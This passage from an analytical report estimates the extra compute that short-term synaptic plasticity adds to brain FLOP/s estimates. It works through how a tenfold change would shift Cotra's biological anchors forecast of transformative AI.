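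Adam Marblestone, then at Google DeepMind, gave the highest best guess of the four, at 10 to 100 FLOPs. He argued that slow adjustments to a synapse add few FLOPs, and that extra FLOPs are more likely to come from what the synapse computes at each spike. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone* lists recent spiking, neuromodulators and ion concentrations among the factors that might determine a synapse's response. He would find thousands of FLOPs per spike very strange, partly because a synapse has room for a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy.

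Others were more sceptical of simple models. Erik De Schutter told Carlsmith that evolution works by adding complexity, and that many common simplifications in neuroscience lack a solid scientific basis. Eric Jonas was unconvinced by every argument he had heard for a limit on how much state a neuron can store. If synapses also store far more than Pearlmutter supposes, Pearlmutter's reason for expecting short-term plasticity to add little computation no longer holds. But neither objection is specific to short-term plasticity, and none of the four conversations above produced a separate number for it.

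### Counting the operations

The count of operations below is original to this report and comes directly from the form of the Tsodyks–Markram model given earlier. It assumes an event-driven update, in which the computer recalculates a synapse's state only when a spike arrives. For each synapse, the computer stores u, R and the time of the last spike.

| Operation when a spike arrives | FLOPs, exponentials calculated | FLOPs, exponentials looked up |
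|---|---|---|
| Find the time since the last spike | 1 | 1 |
| Let u decay over that time | 12 | 3 |
| Let R recover over that time | 14 | 5 |
| Raise u by U(1 − u) | 3 | 3 |
| Calculate the response, A·u·R | 2 | 2 |
| Reduce R by u·R | 1 | 1 |
| Add the response to the receiving neuron | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 16 |

The two exponentials account for most of the computation. Each counts as ten operations in the middle column, a convention that Carlsmith quotes from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. A computer can instead read approximate values from a stored table, and each lookup counts as one operation in the last column. This should lose little accuracy, since Carlsmith expects 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, to be precise enough for synapses.

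At 34 FLOPs per spike, the estimate for the whole brain is about 3e14 to 3e16 FLOP/s, or about 2e14 to 2e16 with lookups. A synapse that only depresses takes fewer FLOPs per spike (19, or 10 with lookups) because u never changes.

These figures are above Carlsmith's 1 to 10 FLOPs but well below 100, so they affect the bottom of his range much more than the top. His lower limit of 1e13 FLOP/s is based on one addition per spike. If every synapse needs the full update, the lower limit rises about 34-fold. The total then stays below 1e15 FLOP/s only if fewer than about 3e13 spikes pass through synapses each second, a tenth of the number in his appendix.

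Short-term plasticity adds memory traffic as well as FLOPs. For each spike, the computer reads one stored number for a static synapse, but with this model it reads several and writes three back. Carlsmith deliberately sets memory aside, although he notes that it is often the real bottleneck. Izhikevich, for example, lacked the memory to store all the synaptic weights in his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

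### Why the clock matters more than the equations

Many brain simulations instead use time-step updates, which recalculate every synapse at every step. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, each step takes about 4 FLOPs, with one multiplication for u and three operations for R. With steps of 1 millisecond, that is 4,000 FLOPs per synapse per second, or 4e17 to 4e18 FLOP/s for the brain. Storing the missing fraction, 1 − R, instead of R would halve the number of operations, but even the lower end would be above Carlsmith's limit of 1e17 FLOP/s.

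The same equations therefore take about 120 times as many operations with time steps as with event-driven updates if synapses receive one spike a second, and about 1,200 times as many at 0.1 spikes a second. Time steps would take fewer operations only above roughly 150 spikes a second.

Carlsmith's range is based on the assumption that synapses need no computation between spikes, which he makes for simple models where the weight stays constant during that time. With short-term plasticity, the weight changes between spikes because u and R keep changing after each one.

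Event-driven updates are still valid here because the exponential formulas given earlier exactly describe how each variable changes between spikes, and neither affects the other during that time. The values between spikes don't have to be computed, since the synapse affects the receiving neuron only when a spike arrives.

The two methods agree for the depressing synapse in the earlier example. Its first spike leaves R at 0.50, and the next spike comes 50 milliseconds later. A time-step simulation multiplies the missing 0.50 by 0.99875 fifty times, which brings R to 0.53 and takes about 200 FLOPs for both variables. The event-driven update reaches the same value in one calculation. It also works with less precise numbers. In the time-step simulation, each step raises R by only about 0.0006, while evenly spaced 8-bit values between 0 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding would leave R stuck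 at 0.50.

Models differ in whether they update synapses at every time step or only when spikes arrive. Carlsmith describes a large cortical simulator from 2009 that updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used time steps throughout in their 2008 estimates for emulating a whole brain. Their estimates range from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 1e43 for the random behaviour of single molecules, with a network of spiking neurons at 1e18. Carlsmith points out that the 1e18 figure doesn't fit their own method, since 1e15 entities at 10 FLOPs per step and 1,000 steps a second would give 1e19. With either figure, most of the gap between their estimate and an event-driven one comes from updating synapses that have received no spike, so the gap isn't evidence that synapses are complicated.

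### When the cheaper count fails

Some neurons in early sensory systems and in invertebrates release transmitter continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, so a simulation has no quiet intervals to skip at their synapses. If only 1% of the brain's synapses had to be updated at every time step for this reason, they would require 4e15 to 4e16 FLOP/s, more than all the other synapses combined would require with event-driven updates.

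Interactions between variables can also remove the exact solution, though not always. Residual calcium speeds up vesicle refilling, for instance, which the basic model leaves out. Suppose that the refilling rate rises in proportion to residual calcium, which decays exponentially from a level c with time constant τ_c. After an interval Δt, the missing fraction of vesicles has shrunk by the factor

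exp[−Δt/τ_d − k·c·τ_c·(1 − exp(−Δt/τ_c))]

where k determines how strongly calcium speeds up refilling. This adds about 17 FLOPs, for a total of about 51 per spike.

If calcium also moved vesicles between several states of readiness, there might be no such formula. A simulation could then take small steps just after each spike, while calcium is changing quickly, and skip the rest of the interval. A hundred steps at 10 FLOPs each would take about 1,000 FLOPs per spike, ten times Carlsmith's upper figure. But the evidence so far for extra vesicle states comes from measurements at particular synapses, which don't show that a network needs such detail to perform its tasks.

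### Sharing one state along an axon

The operation count could also be much lower than 34 FLOPs. All the synapses on one axon receive the same spikes, so if they also had the same U, τ_f and τ_d, a computer could calculate u and R once per spike for the whole axon. Each synapse would then need only a multiplication by its own A and an addition.

| What the synapses on an axon share | FLOPs per spike through synapse | FLOP/s for the brain |
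|---|---|---|
| All constants except A | About 2 | 2e13 to 2e15 |
| Time constants only | About 11 | 1e14 to 1e16 |
| Nothing, with exponentials looked up | 16 | 2e14 to 2e16 |
| Nothing, with exponentials calculated | 34 | 3e14 to 3e16 |

Because of the differences between target cells described earlier, some axons can't use a single state, but this adds few operations if the synapses fall into a few groups. With ten groups among 1,000 synapses, the shared calculations come to about 0.3 FLOPs per synapse. Differences between individual synapses add more. If each synapse has its own U but they share time constants, the computer can still calculate the exponentials once per axon, but about 11 FLOPs remain for each synapse, close to the top of Carlsmith's range of 1 to 10.

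Random release further limits which variables synapses can share. In the model of Maass and Zador (1998), each spike either triggers a release or fails to, and the probability of release depends on facilitation and depletion. If two synapses on the same axon start out identical but only one releases a vesicle, their vesicle supplies differ at the next spike. They can still share u, which depends only on when spikes arrive, but each needs its own R.

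A shared R would still give the correct average if vesicles release and recover independently, because the expected release is proportional to the number available. This may be enough where a neuron adds up many similar inputs. If the variability itself matters, random draws add a modest number of operations. Each draw takes about six operations with a simple random number generator, plus a comparison, so a synapse with three release sites would need about 20 more operations, or 55 in total. Carlsmith also expects modeling randomness to take little computation, although De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain uses randomness in more complicated ways.

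### Adding the rest of the synapse

Short-term plasticity is only part of what a detailed synapse model might include. In 2010, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that each spike at a synapse takes at least 50 FLOPs. About 40 of these reproduce the shape of the receiving cell's electrical response over some 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 are for learning. With 240 trillion synapses and 5 spikes a second, the synapses alone would need about 6e16 FLOP/s. Marblestone doubted that a simulation would need to recompute the exact shape of the response every time, and expected to be able to simplify this calculation or leave it out.

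Adding all the operations for short-term plasticity to Sarpeshkar's estimate gives about 83 FLOPs per spike, which is still below Carlsmith's 100. At Sarpeshkar's firing rate and synapse count, the total is about 1e17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. A higher firing rate could push the total above that range without any more detail in the model. If 1e15 synapses received 10 spikes a second, which Carlsmith considers possible but unlikely, the 34-FLOP update alone would need about 3e17 FLOP/s.

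## What the estimate does to biological anchors timelines

A higher FLOP estimate for the brain leads to a later date in any AI forecast based on the brain's computing power. The best-known such forecast is the biological anchors model, from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and when a developer could afford that much compute. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her figure for the brain draws on Carlsmith's report.

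### From the brain to a date

The model has four steps:

1. Estimate the brain's FLOP/s. Cotra's central figure is 1e15.
2. Adjust for how AI compares with evolved brains. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or 1e16 FLOP/s, to work at human speed.
3. Calculate the compute needed to train such a model with 2020 algorithms.
4. Project when cheaper computing, bigger budgets and better algorithms will make that training run affordable.

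The adjustment in step 2 is a judgement about how good AI designs were in 2020. Cotra also cites a brief comparison in which human technologies typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts.

For most of the forecast, step 3 uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of FLOPs the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes the model to process as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. K·P^α is the number of training examples. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as many examples. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or harmed it. Cotra thought H could be anywhere from one second to several years, and called it her biggest source of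 uncertainty.

In her middle case, the horizon is about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. A model with F at 1e16 has about 3e14 parameters by her rule, and K is about 1,700, so the formula gives about 2e35 FLOP. Her simulation, which draws the factors from ranges, gives a lower median for this case, 3e34 FLOP.

Cotra made six estimates of training compute, called the biological anchors, and gave each a probability. The last column below shows how much each estimate grows if brain FLOP/s rises tenfold and the rest of her model stays the same.

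| Anchor | Probability | Median training FLOP | Effect of tenfold brain FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 1e28 | 10-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 1e31 | 63-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3e34 | 63-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 1e38 | 63-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3e33 | 10-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 1e41 | None directly |
| None of these is enough | 10% | – | – |

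Brain FLOP/s affects the three neural network anchors in two ways, because Cotra sets the number of parameters at about a thirtieth of F, so a larger F also means more parameters and more training data. If F is ten times larger, total training compute rises by a factor of 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. In the genome anchor, the number of parameters stays at 7.5e8, one for each byte of the human genome, so only F grows. The lifetime anchor multiplies brain FLOP/s by the billion seconds it takes a person to reach peak productivity, and then by about 1,000 because AI learns less efficiently than people do.

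The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total operations performed by all nervous systems over some 600 million years, using a nematode worm's 10,000 FLOP/s as the average. It doesn't depend on an estimate for the human brain, but Cotra's figure for the worm amounts to roughly one FLOP/s for each of its 7,500 or so synapses. Anyone who raises the estimate of the FLOP/s needed for a human synapse should probably raise the worm's as well.

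Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a walkthrough of the model in 2022. The walkthrough swaps the probabilities that Cotra's draft gives for the short and long horizons. It reports that the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### The delay from a tenfold rise

Step 4 depends on effective compute, which Tom Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy defines as physical compute multiplied by the gains from better software. If the training requirement rises by some factor, the delay is the time that effective compute takes to grow by the same factor:

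delay in years = log(factor) / log(yearly growth)

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compares Cotra and Davidson's forecast that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year with the 10.7-fold annual growth in Epoch AI's later data. A tenfold increase in the compute requirement therefore delays the timeline by 1.8 years at the forecast rate, or about 1 year at the measured rate.

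Slower growth lengthens the delay. Cotra expected spending to increase rapidly until 2025, with more gradual trends after that. In Epoch AI's summary, the price of computing then halves every 2.5 years, spending doubles every 2 years, and algorithms double in efficiency every 2 to 3 years. Together these trends amount to growth of about 2.5-fold a year, so the delay is about 2.6 years. Cotra also capped spending on a training run at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and the delay from a tenfold rise is about four years.

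| Rise in training compute | What would cause it | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4-fold | Full short-term plasticity update, same parameters | 1.2 years | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 10-fold | Tenfold brain FLOP/s, same parameters | 1.8 years | 1.0 year | 2.6 years |
| 30-fold | Tenfold brain FLOP/s, four times the parameters | 2.7 years | 1.4 years | 3.8 years |
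| 63-fold | Tenfold brain FLOP/s, ten times the parameters | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 4.6 years |

A correction for short-term plasticity should probably raise F in Cotra's model and leave P alone. Entering a tenfold higher brain figure raises both, which produces the 63-fold rise for the neural network anchors. P rises because Cotra's rule for parameters comes from existing neural networks, where a model that does more arithmetic usually has more weights to train. Short-term plasticity adds arithmetic to synapses that are already there. Its variables, u and R, are temporary values that training doesn't have to find, and the brain still has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, in line with Cotra's 3e14 parameters.

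Training might still have to set the constants that control these dynamics. The Tsodyks–Markram model has four per synapse (A, U, τ_f and τ_d), while a static synapse has only its weight. If training had to set all four separately for every synapse, P would rise fourfold and the training data about threefold, which gives the 30-fold row. That is close to a worst case for this model, because similar synapses could share some constants.

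The operation count also doesn't support a tenfold rise. The midpoints of Carlsmith's ranges are 1e14 spikes through synapses per second and 10 FLOPs for each, which multiply to Cotra's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s. Adding the full 34-FLOP update to those 10 makes the total 4.4 times as large. If all the synapses on an axon share one state, the update takes about 2 FLOPs and delays the timeline by under two months at the expected growth rate.

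Other inputs move the forecast much further. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, while her own conservative settings gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. The conservative median was 2090, about 40 years later than her best-guess median.

### Whether AI has to pay for the brain's mechanisms

These delays follow only if AI needs more compute whenever the brain turns out to perform more operations. Carlsmith's estimate doesn't support that assumption, because it is an estimate of how much compute would be enough to match the brain, not of the minimum needed. For example, short-term plasticity may give the brain a few seconds of memory, but a transformer already gets memory by storing the earlier words of a text. Adding the compute for short-term plasticity to the transformer's requirement would count the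 same function twice.

Comparisons with animals also weaken the case for a delay. Cotra used the same number of FLOPs per spike for mice as for people. On that basis, Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the largest language models of 2020 as a bit smaller than mouse brains, and earlier large models as closer to honeybee brains. If every synapse took ten times as many FLOPs, the same models would be ten times smaller relative to every animal brain, but just as capable. That would suggest that AI gets more out of each FLOP than Cotra assumed, which is a reason to reduce the tenfold adjustment in step 2. That reduction could largely cancel out the increase in FLOPs per synapse.

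Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, rejected the method altogether in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". The essay opens with an imaginary argument with Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected AI methods to change too much to treat the change as steady algorithmic progress. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900, but people could in 1920. If he is right, counting synaptic operations more carefully only adds precision to a number that doesn't determine the date. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

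Karnofsky answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions about AI development that Cotra explicitly doesn't make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends the method as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. Training one giant model by trial and error is a brute-force approach, so Epoch AI suggests treating the year it becomes affordable as a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because compute may not be the only obstacle. Karnofsky notes that giving a model enough attempts at the hardest tasks could be prohibitively difficult.

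Under this defence, the anchors only provide an upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. Adding short-term plasticity would then move the bound later but provide little evidence about the actual arrival date.

### How the forecast has held up

The growth rate of effective compute has mattered far more than a tenfold error in the brain estimate would. Davidson's 2023 model added the effect of AI on AI research to Cotra's framework, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked its inputs against Epoch AI's data. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to become only 30% more efficient each year. The measured gain was about 200% a year, a tripling. On a logarithmic scale, this underestimate accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the expected and measured growth in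 effective compute.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. Her chief source measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose roughly 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers have no simple benchmark for it to optimise directly. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and that harder tasks had more.

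This kind of progress is still difficult to measure. Epoch AI points out that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, because the measured gains also come from better training data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That rate applies to catching up with earlier models, and the most advanced models may not improve at the same rate.

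Crox's version of Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 with Epoch AI's figures. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034, but Crox also lowered the compute requirement, on the grounds that AI could already do a small share of AI research.

Effective compute that grows 10.7-fold a year for five years ends up about 230 times higher than if it had grown 3.6-fold a year, which more than offsets even the 63-fold rise. The choice of anchor has mattered much less. Alexander finds that keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He concludes that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, but that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect AI sooner than 2050.

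In his 2026 retrospective, Alexander cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, showing that AI could do most tasks that take people seconds, was making progress on those that take hours, and was close to managing those that take a day. He concludes that this rules out the short-horizon anchor, since AI had passed the range of seconds without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon refers to feedback during training, not to the length of the tasks a finished model can do. Training runs have probably not reached the compute that anchor calls for either. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP in 2020, and six years of 10.7-fold annual growth would bring effective compute to about 1e29, roughly a hundredth of the short-horizon median.

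AI at this level of compute can do hours of human work, which is some evidence that the higher anchors are too high, although such AI still falls short of Cotra's definition of transformative AI. If growth continues at the same rate, effective compute will reach the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031. A tenfold increase to account for short-term plasticity would delay that to 2032.
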